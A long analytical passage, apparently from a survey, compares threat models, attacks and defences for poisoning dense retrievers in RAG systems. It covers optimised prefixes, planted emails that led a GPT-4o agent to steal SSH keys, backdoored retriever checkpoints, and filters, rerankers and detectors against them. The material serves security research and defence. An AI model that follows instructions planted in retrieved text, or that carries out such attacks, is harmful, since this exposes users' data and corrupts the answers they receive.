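Ben-Tov and Sharif defend the assumption that the attacker knows the model's weights by pointing to how widely open models are used. They cite MiniLM's downloads and its more than 70,000 appearances in GitHub projects. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues call the same assumption unrealistic because deployed systems often use closed models, such as OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small.

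Usage figures support both sides. Hugging Face counted 254 million downloads of MiniLM in one month in mid-2026, and the analyst firm theCUBE Research puts the total for seven months of that year at about 1.55 billion. Downloads are a poor measure of how many organisations use a model, because automated systems fetch the same file repeatedly, but MiniLM is clearly in wide use. OpenRouter's *Text Embedding Models* ranks embedding models by the amount of text customers send through its service. Its top three are Qwen3 Embedding 8B, text-embedding-3-small and BGE-M3, of which the first and third are open. The ranking leaves out anyone who runs a model locally or buys directly from OpenAI.

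There is therefore a good chance that a given system runs a public model, but an attacker still has to learn which one, and download counts can only narrow the guess.

Closed weights also protect less than they seem to if the model's owner sells vectors, which Chang and colleagues use much as *TROPT* does. They split the attacker's text into a malicious instruction and a short prefix, which can be as short as ten tokens and exists only to get the instruction retrieved. To find the prefix, they keep a table of probabilities for every token at every position and improve it in rounds:

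1. Draw a batch of prefixes at random according to the table.
2. Join each prefix to the instruction, buy the vector of the result, and measure its cosine similarity to the target query.
3. Keep the best-scoring fraction of the batch.
4. Raise the probabilities of the tokens that appear in the prefixes kept.

The update for token v at position i is:

$$p_i^{\text{new}}(v)=(1-\alpha)\,p_i(v)+\alpha\,\hat p_i(v)$$

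Here p̂ is the share of the kept prefixes that have v at that position, and α sets how fast the table changes. Suppose the vocabulary has 30,000 tokens, all equally likely at first, and α is 0.5. A token that appears in 30% of the kept prefixes jumps from a probability of 0.003% to about 15%. Good tokens quickly take up most of the probability, whereas trying every token once at each of ten positions would take 300,000 requests.

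Chang and colleagues prove that the number of requests grows only with the logarithm of vocabulary size. The proof assumes that each token adds a fixed amount to the score regardless of the other tokens, which isn't true of a neural network that reads them together. Better evidence comes from the experiments, in which the attack achieved nearly 100% retrieval across 11 benchmarks and eight embedding models, for as little as $0.21 per target query on OpenAI's models.

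In the same benchmarks, the malicious text was never retrieved without a prefix. It was an instruction to run a program, which has little to do with any user's question. Unoptimised passages usually succeeded in the Joint-GCG results, but those passages answered the user's question. Optimisation therefore matters most to attackers whose text is unrelated to the question.

### What an outsider can learn from the results

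An attacker who can get neither weights nor vectors may still be able to see the system's outputs. A search page usually shows about ten results, far fewer than MCARA needs, but ReGENT works with three. Song and colleagues also tried ReGENT on two systems that combine coCondenser with the keyword formula BM25. One uses coCondenser to rerank BM25's results, and the other merges the two methods. The attack succeeded more than 40% of the time on both, although the test used only 50 queries.

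*RIPRAG* (2025) describes any attack that uses an open retriever's gradients as "essentially still a white-box method". Its own attack learns only from the target system's outputs. This description gets the access requirements backwards, because an attacker with an open surrogate can prepare the whole attack without contacting the target, whereas the attacker in *RIPRAG* must be able to query it repeatedly. An operator can limit or log those queries. The criticism is still partly fair, since gradients from an open model help only if the target behaves similarly.

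### Whether the attacker knows the query

*Sweeping Promptable Spoofs under the DirtyRAG* (ICLR 2026) criticizes attacks on known queries, arguing that the attacker would have to watch conversations live, write a passage for the query and insert it before the system searches. An operator could stop this by freezing the corpus or setting a time limit.

Li, Cao and colleagues make much the same point in *Someone Hid It!*, calling it nearly impossible to alter a document immediately after seeing a user's query. In *MIRAGE*, Chen, He and colleagues (2025) add that researchers underestimate how hard real attacks are when they assume white-box access or known queries.

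This objection holds against an attacker who waits to see the query, but not against one who guesses it in advance. An attacker can predict, for example, that employees will ask how to claim travel expenses. GASLITE needs only a sample of queries on a topic, which a language model can write, so freezing the corpus would stop it only if the attacker's text had not yet been added. Wording is the harder problem, because an attack tuned to one phrasing might fail on another, and tests on a single known query don't measure this.

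DirtyRAG avoids the problem with an attack that is both query-blind and black-box. A generator writes the passages, and the attacker can prompt it to include any message. According to the paper, earlier attacks have two other weaknesses. Their text is so unnatural that a simple language-model filter separates it from ordinary text with an AUC of at least 0.9, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. And even when the system retrieves the passage, the language model may not do what the attacker wants. The paper also introduces RAGAttack Bench, a benchmark meant to reflect realistic attacks.

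In *PIDP-Attack* (2026), the attacker doesn't need to know the user's question, which may have nothing to do with the attacker's subject, but must be able to alter it. The attacker adds a suffix to every question on its way to the system and plants a few passages that match a question of the attacker's choosing. The suffix steers retrieval towards those passages. The paper calls both kinds of access realistic, but someone who can rewrite users' questions in transit has already compromised part of the system, which seems harder than predicting what people will ask about a well-known subject.

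### Which corpora outsiders can read and edit

Ben-Tov and Sharif list collections that take text from strangers, including Wikipedia, Reddit comments, open-source documentation, customer-service records and attackers' own web pages. Xu and colleagues reply that corpus injection can be difficult in real deployments, such as those that search curated scientific papers or official technical documentation.

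Documentation could go on either list, because an open-source project may accept a paragraph from anyone, while a manufacturer's own staff write its manuals. An attacker's access depends on who approves a change before the retriever indexes it and how often the operator updates the index. A one-time copy of Wikipedia is closed to later edits, even though the live site is open. A collection of scientific papers that is updated weekly may be open to anyone who can get a paper into its source.

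Researchers also disagree about whether an attacker can read the corpus. Li, Cao and colleagues consider it nearly impossible, while the attacks by Xu and colleagues depend on knowing what the corpus contains. They have different systems in mind. Anyone can obtain a corpus of public papers, but outsiders usually can't read a company's contracts. Ben-Tov and Sharif do without reading access because large public corpora change constantly.

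*The RAG Paradox* (2025) points out that when a system shows its sources, usually to earn users' trust, it also reveals which websites it draws on. The paper assumes an attacker who knows nothing about the query, the retriever or the corpus, and who uses the displayed sources to decide where to place poisoned documents. This works only if the sources accept contributions, as a public forum does but a government statistics site probably doesn't.

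Email is the obvious way into a private collection. An employee's mailbox accepts messages from strangers, and an assistant that searches the mailbox will index them. Chang and colleagues used email to insert one malicious item without reading anything else in the collection.

### Getting at the training data

Liu and colleagues, who built CAREAttack, argue that poisoning a retriever's training data is often impractical because developers keep the data private. This is a good reason for an attacker to edit a finished model instead, but it doesn't apply to every retriever. Liu and colleagues also conflate reading the training data with contributing to it.

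MiniLM is a counterexample to the first point. Hugging Face's *all-MiniLM-L6-v2* page lists the model's training sets, which include Stack Exchange, Yahoo Answers, WikiAnswers and ELI5 (questions and answers from Reddit). Ordinary users of those sites wrote much of this text, so a patient attacker could in principle have written some of it too.

The amount of data is a greater obstacle. MiniLM's developers trained it on 1.17 billion pairs. Long and colleagues altered 20% of the training pairs in their grammar attack, and the same share of MiniLM's data would be 234 million pairs. Even an attacker who controlled all 304,525 pairs of duplicate-question titles from Stack Exchange would have only 0.03% of the total. TrojanRAG succeeded with about 2%, but its attacker also ran the training. The attacker would also have to write the posts before the developers collected their data.

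A company that adapts an existing retriever may use far fewer pairs. The Natural Questions portion of MiniLM's training data has 100,231 pairs, and 20% of that is about 20,000. The attacker could produce that many altered pairs with a script, but would also have to get the victim to download the altered dataset. Clop and Teglia concede that their own backdoor requires this extra step.

Some developers fine-tune on public pairs. Microsoft describes a medical retriever from NeuML, trained to match the titles and abstracts of papers in PubMed, a public index of medical research. It had 141,000 downloads, and more than 30 medical applications used it. One example can't show how common the practice is, or how many developers would take their pairs from an unknown source. For an attacker, altering a title or abstract in PubMed is also much harder than posting an answer on a forum.

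### Getting a poisoned model adopted

An attacker who supplies the model avoids most of these problems but depends on someone choosing it. To show that the threat is practical, Liu and colleagues cite the 4,463 public GitHub repositories listed under the RAG topic in June 2026. This shows that open RAG software is popular, but not that its users download retrievers from strangers.

Download figures suggest that most malicious uploads would attract few users. According to Hugging Face (2026), the 200 most popular models account for 49.6% of all downloads, and about half of the site's more than two million models have fewer than 200 downloads each. TheCUBE Research found no model published in 2026 among that year's 25 most downloaded. A copy of MiniLM uploaded to Hugging Face by another user, with no sign of being malicious, had 18 downloads in a month, compared with around 250 million for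 the original.

Specialised models are a better route for the attacker. NeuML's retriever scored 95.62% on a set of medical benchmarks, compared with 93.46% for MiniLM, which was enough to give developers a reason to switch. An attacker could likewise train a model that is better for law or medicine, put a backdoor in it and publish it. The attack would reach fewer victims, but in fields where a wrong answer can do serious harm.

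The attacker may also already be inside the supply chain. Liu and colleagues describe an attacker who compromises the update process of a popular retriever, which would reach its existing users without having to persuade them to adopt a new model. Their example of an online shop that edits its own retriever to promote certain products is less convincing, because the shop already controls the ranking and could change it directly.

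### Incidents and demonstrations

A successful test on a real product shows that an attack is possible, but not that criminals are using it. The tests on OpenWebUI and Chat with RTX were demonstrations in which the researchers planted the documents themselves. *The RAG Paradox* also reports demonstrations on deployed systems.

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a poisoned email extract sensitive data without the user doing anything. Chang and colleagues cite it as a real-world incident, but researchers at Aim Security discovered it and reported it to Microsoft. The case is strong evidence that a widely used product was vulnerable through email, but weaker evidence that anyone had attacked it. It also doesn't show that attackers optimise text against dense retrievers, since an email can be retrieved simply because it is relevant to the query.

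The studies of poisoned pairs and supplied checkpoints likewise report experiments on the researchers' own systems. Corpus manipulation has a much longer record outside the laboratory, as search-engine spam. That history supports the assumption that attackers will write to a corpus when it is profitable, but it is little evidence of whether they would make the effort to train a retriever.

### A public web search engine

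Suppose a company wants its product page to rank first on a large search engine that trains its own dense retriever and keeps the weights private. The company controls its page, can read much of the web and can guess popular queries. It sees about ten results per search.

The easiest attack is to write a relevant page that includes the words people search for. It needs no surrogate and doesn't depend on how the retriever works. The attacker could then train a surrogate on the engine's results and use it to improve the wording, as in MCARA or SentAttack. This would take thousands of searches, which the engine might block, and the page might still miss the first ten results, as nearly all of MCARA's documents did after reranking.

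The company could use known-weight methods only if the engine used a public model, or if the engine's owner sold vectors from the model it used. Otherwise, the company could optimise a string of tokens on another retriever, but such strings have almost never transferred to a different one, so readable text is more likely to work.

The company could also try to push down an unflattering Wikipedia article that ranks highly. An employee could add a few tokens to the article, as Li, Cao and colleagues propose. The effect would probably be small, as it was in their tests, and a Wikipedia editor might remove the odd words within minutes.

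Backdoors are poorly suited to attacking a search engine that trains its own model, because there is no outside supplier to impersonate and the training set is probably too large for one company to affect much. A smaller website that adds search with a downloaded retriever is more exposed. If its owner chooses the model from a public list, an attacker could use known-weight poisoning or supply a backdoored checkpoint.

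### A company assistant over a closed document store

Now suppose a firm's assistant searches internal files and employees' email. An outsider cannot query it, see its answers or read the corpus. This rules out imitation surrogates, which need the system's outputs. The only easy way for the outsider to add text to the corpus is to email an employee.

An attacker may need no access beyond the ability to email an employee. The attacker guesses that the firm uses text-embedding-3-small and that someone will ask "How do I submit my travel reimbursement?", an example from Chang and colleagues. For about $0.21, the attacker finds a prefix that brings a malicious message close to that question in embedding space, then sends the message. In a test with several cooperating agents, one such email made GPT-4o run a program that stole SSH keys in about 80% of trials. The user had only asked for a summary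 of emails on a common subject, and many legitimate emails were relevant to it.

The attack would probably fail if the attacker guessed the wrong model, because the prefix is a string of tokens fitted to one retriever. The attacker could send a separate email for each likely model. Covering 100 possible questions on one model would cost only around $21, but 100 strange emails might attract attention. A plain message about travel expenses would depend less on the model and look less suspicious, although the firm's own instructions might rank above it.

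In *Backdoor in the Loop*, the attacker supplies the retriever and needs no write access, which suits a closed store, but uses knowledge of the corpus to choose training passages. An outsider could train on public business documents instead and hope that the backdoor pushed useful evidence out of the results. That might work, since the attack only has to make the retriever prefer bad matches, but Xu and colleagues did not test it on a corpus unknown to the attacker. The outsider could keep a particular document in the results only by knowing of one in the store, such as a public manual that the firm had copied.

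An attacker using DisarmRAG or TrojanRAG could plant the text by email, but would then have to get both the model and the email into the same firm. With poisoned pairs, the firm must also fine-tune its retriever on the attacker's data before the planted email can work. An attacker who can already send email has little reason to attempt either, unless they want to control answers on a broad topic or affect many firms that use the same model.

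An attack is much easier for an employee than for any outsider. Someone with an ordinary account may be able to find out which retriever the assistant uses, ask it thousands of questions, read many of the files and save new ones. Closing the store to the public doesn't prevent this, and the imitation attacks that were impossible from outside become possible.

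## Which attacks defenders can detect or blunt

An attacker with the right access can still fail if the operator notices the planted text or the system ranks it too low. Operators can check the documents for signs of attack, change how the system searches and answers, or test the retriever. Most of these defences work only on some attacks, and many cause false alarms or make ordinary search worse.

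### Filters for strange text

The simplest filter uses perplexity, the measure of awkward text that SilentRetrieval keeps low. For a text of n tokens, it is:

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

If a language model gives every token in a passage a probability of 1 in 30, the passage's perplexity is 30. Nonsense strings contain many low-probability tokens, so their perplexity can reach the hundreds or thousands. The operator rejects or reviews any passage whose perplexity is above a chosen threshold.

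Qian tested this filter and three others on passages from four attacks. One of the others uses GPT-4 to judge the text. Another is a simplified version of a detector called RAGuard, trained on examples of Zhong and colleagues' passages. The last measures how far a passage's vector lies from those of ordinary passages. The table shows the share of attack passages that each filter caught.

| Filter | Zhong and colleagues' attack | PoisonedRAG | GASLITE, fluent version | SilentRetrieval |
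|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity above 50 | 94.2% | 78.6% | 12.3% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4 | 89.3% | 71.4% | 24.6% | 14.2% |
| RAGuard, simplified | 67.8% | 52.3% | 41.7% | 34.2% |
| Distance from ordinary vectors | 72.4% | 58.9% | 38.4% | 31.6% |

The filters caught most of the token strings but few of the fluent passages. The GASLITE figures come from Qian's own version of the attack, which favours readable text. The original produces nonsense that a perplexity filter catches easily.

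Even the 94.2% comes with many false alarms. About 5% of ordinary passages have a perplexity above 48.6, so a threshold of 50 would flag nearly that share of the corpus. In Qian's corpus of 361,000 passages, that is up to 18,000 false alarms. The same threshold would catch about 3,250 of Zhong and colleagues' passages, or only 300 of SilentRetrieval's. Qian gives no false-alarm rates for the other filters.

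A perplexity threshold that suits one collection may not suit another. In *RAGPart & RAGMask*, Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025) found an average perplexity of 143 for unaltered documents, compared with 28.4 in Qian's study, which used the same language model. Copying the user's query into a document lowered its perplexity, to 119 in a test on Natural Questions. A perplexity filter would therefore be more likely to remove the original document than the attacked one.

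Spam filters are better suited to catching copied queries because they look for suspicious use of search terms. Liu and colleagues tested one on MCARA, which swaps words for synonyms, and on the other attacks in their comparison. They also measured perplexity and asked five people whether each text looked unaltered, using 32 examples per attack.

| Attack | Flagged, loosest spam threshold | Flagged, strictest spam threshold | Perplexity | Judged unaltered by people |
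|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query stuffing | 31.4% | 90.1% | 110.6 | 6% |
| TF-IDF synonyms | 18.3% | 78.2% | 111.5 | 7% |
| PRADA | 10.1% | 53.1% | 86.3 | 62% |
| PAT | 8.2% | 46.0% | 62.2 | 76% |
| MCARA | 6.9% | 44.1% | 58.1 | 82% |
| None | not reported | not reported | 43.1 | 85% |

MCARA was the hardest to detect on every measure. At its strictest threshold, the spam filter flagged 44.1% of MCARA's documents, but this doesn't show how well that threshold works, because Liu and colleagues did not run the filter on unaltered documents. If the filter also flags 40% of unaltered documents, it can barely distinguish MCARA's edits from ordinary text.

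Human readers missed most of SilentRetrieval's passages. In Qian's study, ten annotators rated 150 documents of each type and flagged 83.3% of Zhong and colleagues' passages, 14.7% of SilentRetrieval's and 7.3% of ordinary ones. The rate for SilentRetrieval was about twice the rate for ordinary passages, but with samples of this size the difference could be due to chance.

Passages planted for a backdoor can look even more ordinary, because the attack relies mostly on the altered retriever to rank them highly. Long and colleagues compared 100 of their ungrammatical passages with 210,000 from Wikipedia. A language model gave the two groups heavily overlapping likelihoods, while the likelihoods of ten passages from Zhong and colleagues were clearly different. Vector length did not distinguish the ungrammatical passages from ordinary text either.

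Limiting vector length, which nearly eliminated Zhong and colleagues' attack on Contriever, would do nothing for a retriever that compares only direction.

Attackers who know about these filters can adapt. Adaptive versions of GASLITE kept most of their success against a perplexity filter, and attackers can also get around limits on vector length.

A filter that deletes suspicious documents can help an attacker. In *Someone Hid It!*, the attacker adds ten tokens to a document to push it down the results. If a perplexity filter then removes the document, it hides it more completely than the attack did. Restoring an earlier version of the document would be safer.

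### Rerankers and keyword search

Operators can also use more than one ranking method, so that the attacker's document has to satisfy each of them. A hybrid system combines the dense retriever's ranking with a keyword ranking such as BM25's, and a reranker can then reorder the results. Qian tested both defenses against SilentRetrieval, an attack whose passages start as copies of the best genuine match for a query.

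| System | Attack passage in the top 10 | False answer endorsed |
|---|---|---|
| Dense retriever alone | 84.6% | 57.5% |
| With keyword search | 79.2% | 52.3% |
| With a reranker | 73.2% | 46.8% |
| With both | 67.3% | 41.5% |

The two defences together kept out about a fifth of the passages that had reached the top 10. Larger rerankers helped somewhat. Without keyword search, the 22-million-parameter reranker in the table lowered the rate to 73.2% and added 120 milliseconds of delay, while one with 220 million parameters lowered it to 68.4% and added 340 milliseconds. An attacker who prepared for both defences recovered 4.3 of the 17.3 percentage points lost.

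Reranking and keyword search work much better against irrelevant documents than against relevant but false ones. A reranker scores passages for relevance and can't check whether they are true. The reranker in Liu and colleagues' system left almost none of MCARA's documents in its top 10, and passages optimised for Contriever with HotFlip had no effect on BM25, a keyword search method. Keyword search probably offers little protection against *Confundo*, because its passages repeat the words of the question.

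Qian also tried to limit the influence of any one passage by having the language model answer from each retrieved passage separately and returning the most common answer. With five passages, the system gave the false answer for 38.2% of questions, down from 57.5%. With ten passages, the rate was 31.4%.

Combining this vote with keyword search and a reranker lowered the rates to 25.6% and 21.3%, but the system took six times as long to answer with five passages and 11 times as long with ten. The vote would presumably help less if the attacker planted several passages for one question. Pathmanathan and colleagues object that such defences also assume each genuine passage can answer the question on its own, which is often untrue.

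### Rewriting the query

Rewriting the query before the search can remove a backdoor's trigger. Long and colleagues tested this on WebQuestions by asking ChatGPT to paraphrase queries that contained grammar errors. The collection held 210,000 passages, 100 of them planted. The table shows how often the backdoored retriever returned a planted passage.

| Query | Top 5 | Top 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Without errors | 0.15% | 1.43% |
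| With errors | 6.59% | 15.26% |
| With errors, then paraphrased | 0.10% | 1.33% |

Paraphrasing queries reduced the attack's success to the level seen on clean queries. Long and colleagues call this defence impractical, partly because developers would have to anticipate the attack. But the prompt they gave ChatGPT for paraphrasing did not mention grammar or backdoors, so an operator who paraphrased every query could stop this attack without knowing about it. Their other objection, that paraphrasing may change what the user meant, is stronger. They did not measure how often the retriever still found the right document after paraphrasing.

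Paraphrasing works less well when the trigger is part of the question's meaning. A rewritten question about who wrote a book may well still contain "author", one of the triggers Xu and colleagues used, and rewriting a question about nutrition does not change its topic. Rewriting only the follow-up queries in Xu and colleagues' search agent would not help either, because the system sends the user's original question with each one.

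### RAGPart and RAGMask

Pathmanathan and colleagues designed two defences against documents that rank highly only because an attacker has added something to them. RAGPart limits how much any one part of a document can affect its rank:

1. Split each document into N fragments and encode each fragment separately.
2. Form every possible combination of k fragments and average the vectors in each combination.
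3. Run a separate search for each combination, so that every document competes in several rankings.
4. Return the documents that appear most often in the top results.

With N = 5 and k = 3, there are ten rankings. In the toy case from the first section, the attacker edited document T until it scored 0.8 and overtook B at 0.7. Suppose the edit affects only one of T's five fragments, which scores 0.95, while the other four score 0.2. Combinations of three fragments average 0.45 if they include the edited one and 0.2 otherwise. If B's combinations still score about 0.7, T never overtakes it.

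Attackers can spread their text over several fragments. If n fragments contain attacker text, and a combination fails only when it includes at least two of them, the number of failed combinations is:

$$\binom{N}{k}-\binom{N-n}{k}-n\binom{N-n}{k-1}$$

With N = 5 and k = 3, two altered fragments spoil three of the ten combinations, leaving a clean majority, while three altered fragments spoil seven. A clean majority doesn't guarantee safety, because the search returns several documents and the attacker's may still rank high enough in the vote to be among them.

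At query time, RAGMask retrieves more documents than it needs, hides one short stretch of each document at a time and measures how far the document's score drops. It deletes any stretch that lowers the score by at least a set amount, δ, when hidden, then ranks the shortened documents again.

Pathmanathan and colleagues tested both defences on four attacks in which the attacker had to get an unrelated document retrieved. The hardest was AdvRAGgen, which uses a language model to rewrite the document in readable text. The table gives results for AdvRAGgen on Natural Questions and the share of queries for which the system still found a genuine answer when there was no attack.

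| Retriever | Attack: no defence | Attack: RAGPart | Attack: RAGMask | Genuine: no defence | Genuine: RAGPart | Genuine: RAGMask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 91% | 6% | 8% | 78% | 54% | 69% |
| ANCE | 79% | 3% | 8% | 55% | 18% | 35% |
| Multilingual E5 | 81% | 7% | 4% | 94% | 76% | 80% |
| GTE | 70% | 5% | 7% | 69% | 49% | 59% |

Without a defence, the four attacks had success rates between 10% and 95% on these questions and on a set about finance. RAGPart kept the rates to 14% or less, and RAGMask to 9% or less. The attacks on stronger retrievers were sometimes weak because Pathmanathan and colleagues stopped HotFlip after 30 steps. When they ran it for longer on multilingual E5, its success rate rose to 90% without a defence but never exceeded 2% with RAGPart or 6% with RAGMask.

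RAGPart and RAGMask severely damage ordinary search, although the paper's abstract describes them as preserving usefulness. The share of queries with a genuine result fell by 16 to 37 percentage points with RAGPart and 9 to 20 with RAGMask. With ANCE, RAGPart broke two-thirds of the queries that had worked before, more harm than many attacks would do. RAGMask probably makes search worse because the words that make a genuine document relevant also strongly affect its score, so RAGMask deletes some of them.

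Better settings might reduce the harm to ordinary search. In the main results for RAGMask, attack rates were measured with ten-token masks and ordinary search with one-token masks. A smaller test on the finance questions used the same settings for both. With 25-token masks and δ at 0.05, AdvRAGgen's success fell from 95% to 9%, while the rate of genuine results fell from 74% to 71%. If other retrievers respond in the same way, RAGMask is far more practical than the main results suggest.

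Neither defence can stop a passage that is relevant but false. Pathmanathan and colleagues give the example of a document stating that the capital of France is Berlin. It would rank highly for a question about France's capital without any tricks, so a retrieval defence would have nothing suspicious to remove. SilentRetrieval and *Confundo* exploit this weakness.

### Tracing a false answer to its passages

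After someone notices a false answer, the operator can look for the passages that caused it. The RAGForensics method gives the suspect answer and the retrieved passages to a language model and asks which passages are responsible. This can help the operator clean up the corpus, but only after a user has received the false answer.

*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* presents TRACE, which looks for the attacker's answer before the language model replies. It calculates how strongly each token x_i in a retrieved passage influences the probability that the model will begin its reply with y, the words "Yes, the answer is:":

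$$\mathrm{Influence}(x_i)=\left\lVert\nabla_{x_i}\log P(y\mid x)\right\rVert$$

TRACE keeps the five most influential tokens in each passage, leaving out punctuation, common words and words from the question. If the same phrase appears in enough passages, TRACE repeats the calculation with that phrase in place of y. It raises an alarm if the same influential tokens recur across passages this time too.

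In tests of TRACE, PoisonedRAG planted five passages for each question, and the system retrieved five. With balanced settings, TRACE detected 88% of attacks and raised a false alarm for 13% of clean questions. Stricter settings lowered the false-alarm rate to 7.7%.

At its most sensitive settings, TRACE caught 95–100% of attacks, compared with 85–99% for the researchers' version of RAGForensics. It was also faster, taking about one second per question on two of the three language models, where RAGForensics took five to nine seconds. The comparison leaves out false alarms, which presumably exceed 13% at those settings.

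False alarms matter because attacks are probably rare. If an attacker targeted one question in 1,000, the balanced settings would produce about 130 false alarms for each real attack. TRACE can also flag genuine passages as an attack when they agree with each other, as they often do when they repeat the correct answer. In 17 test cases where at least three genuine passages supported the correct answer, the false-alarm rate was 39%.

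TRACE would probably miss an attack that plants only one passage per question, as SilentRetrieval does, because its balanced settings require the same phrase in at least four of the five passages. RAGForensics might find that passage, but only after someone questioned the answer.

### Testing the retriever for a backdoor

Developers usually judge a retriever by how often it finds the right document, which reveals little about a backdoor. Long and colleagues compared a backdoored retriever with a normally trained one on clean queries from five datasets. The backdoored retriever's top-5 accuracy was slightly higher on three datasets and at most 1.1 points lower on the others. The attack trains the retriever on ordinary pairs as well as poisoned ones, so it still does well on the kind of queries that developers test.

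Backdoor detectors look for queries that the model treats unusually. One of them, Spectral Signatures, starts from the fact that a backdoor often shifts all triggered queries in a similar direction. It subtracts the average query vector, finds the direction v in which the remaining vectors vary most, and scores each query by how far it lies along that direction:

$$\text{score}_i=\left[(r_i-\bar r)\cdot v\right]^2$$

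Here r_i is the vector for query i and r̄ is the average vector. In the toy case, the backdoored encoder moved the triggered query from (1, 0) to (0.3, 0.95). If a sample contains nine queries at (1, 0) and one at (0.3, 0.95), the triggered query scores 81 times as high as each of the others. Real queries differ far more from one another, so a triggered query would stand out less.

Trigger-inversion tests such as Neural Cleanse and PICCOLO instead try to reconstruct the trigger by searching for a small addition to the input that produces the same unusual behaviour across many queries. If a very short text is enough, the model may have a backdoor. Researchers first designed these tests for classifiers, which have a fixed list of possible outputs. A retriever can return any of millions of documents, so the tester knows much less about what behaviour to look for.

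Xu and colleagues tested how well seven detectors could distinguish triggered questions from clean ones on retrievers with two kinds of backdoor. One kind suppresses useful evidence, and the other keeps returning the same document. The table shows how far each detector's AUROC was from chance, where 0 is no better than guessing and 50 is perfect separation.

| Detector | What it examines | Suppressed evidence | One repeated document |
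|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures | The main direction of variation in query vectors | 46.5 | 40.4 |
| Activation Clustering | Separate groups of query vectors | 41.2 | 35.3 |
| PICCOLO | Possible triggers | 40.0 | 26.7 |
| Neural Cleanse | Possible triggers | 38.2 | 25.0 |
| TopK Instability | Responses to altered queries | 44.6 | 34.0 |
| STRIP | Responses to altered queries | 20.6 | 22.3 |
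| RAP | Responses to altered queries | 11.4 | 6.3 |

Several detectors gave a strong signal, but they would be harder to use in practice than these figures suggest. The measure gives a detector equal credit for scoring triggered questions consistently higher or consistently lower than other questions, so an operator who didn't know the trigger couldn't tell which end of the scale to investigate. Also, the trigger was the word "author", and questions containing it tend to be about similar subjects, so even an intact retriever might place them near one another.

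Xu and colleagues also found that an attacker can weaken most of these signals before publishing the model while keeping the backdoor working.

An operator who finds a backdoor may not be able to remove it. Xu and colleagues trained a backdoored retriever for five more epochs on clean data. Its F1 on HotpotQA was then 55.5 for clean questions but 25.5 for triggered ones, almost unchanged from the original 25.6. Removing 30% of the weights before retraining did not help either. Replacing the retriever with a trusted one and encoding the whole corpus again is safer, since the compromised model also produced the document vectors.

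### Checking where models and data came from

Provenance checks are used to verify who made a file and whether anyone has changed it since. An operator can record a checkpoint's cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if the file does, and compare it with the original publisher's. This would expose an altered file presented as an exact copy of MiniLM. It would also stop a compromised update from silently replacing a retriever the operator has already approved.

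A hash can't show that the publisher is honest. If an unknown publisher releases a medical version of a known retriever, its weights should differ from the original's, and those differences could include a backdoor. The operator would need to know how the publisher trained the model, and preferably be able to repeat the training from a trusted starting point and dataset.

Dataset histories can also help. If an attacker had added grammar errors to 20% of the training pairs in a downloaded dataset, comparing it with the original source would reveal the changes. Checking only whether each document answers its query would miss them, because clean-label poisoning leaves the answers correct. If the attacker contributed the poisoned text to the original source, the comparison would show no changes, and the operator would have to investigate who wrote it.

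### Matching the defence to the attack

Few studies have tested one attack against every defence, so parts of this comparison are inferences from how the defences work.

| Attack | Defences most likely to help | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Token strings for a known retriever (HotFlip, GASLITE) | Perplexity filters, keyword search, RAGPart and RAGMask | Attackers can adapt to the filters |
| Edits guided by a surrogate (MCARA, ReGENT) | Rerankers, and spam filters for stuffed words | Fluent edits to relevant pages may get through |
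| Relevant but false passages (SilentRetrieval, *Confundo*) | Separate answers from each passage, and tracing after a complaint | Several planted passages can outvote genuine ones |
| Poisoned training pairs with planted text | Dataset histories, backdoor tests, and paraphrasing for grammar triggers | Paraphrasing does not remove a topic trigger |
| Supplied checkpoint with planted text (TrojanRAG, DisarmRAG) | Checkpoint histories, backdoor tests and filters for the planted text | Readable planted text can look ordinary |
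| Supplied checkpoint with an untouched corpus (*Backdoor in the Loop*) | Checkpoint histories, backdoor tests and comparison with a trusted retriever | Corpus filters have nothing to find |

In the last case, Xu and colleagues made the retriever return the Wikipedia article on Pavia Cathedral whenever a question contained "author". The article is accurate, readable and unaltered, so it contains nothing that should trigger a perplexity or spam filter. An operator who traced a bad answer back to it would find a genuine document. Deleting the article would remove useful information and leave the retriever compromised.

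An operator could learn more by running the same questions through a trusted retriever and comparing the documents each returns. The backdoored retrievers sometimes returned the article about an Italian cathedral even without the trigger. Returning it for about 20 in every 1,000 unrelated questions would barely affect an accuracy score, but it would be easy to notice in the results.
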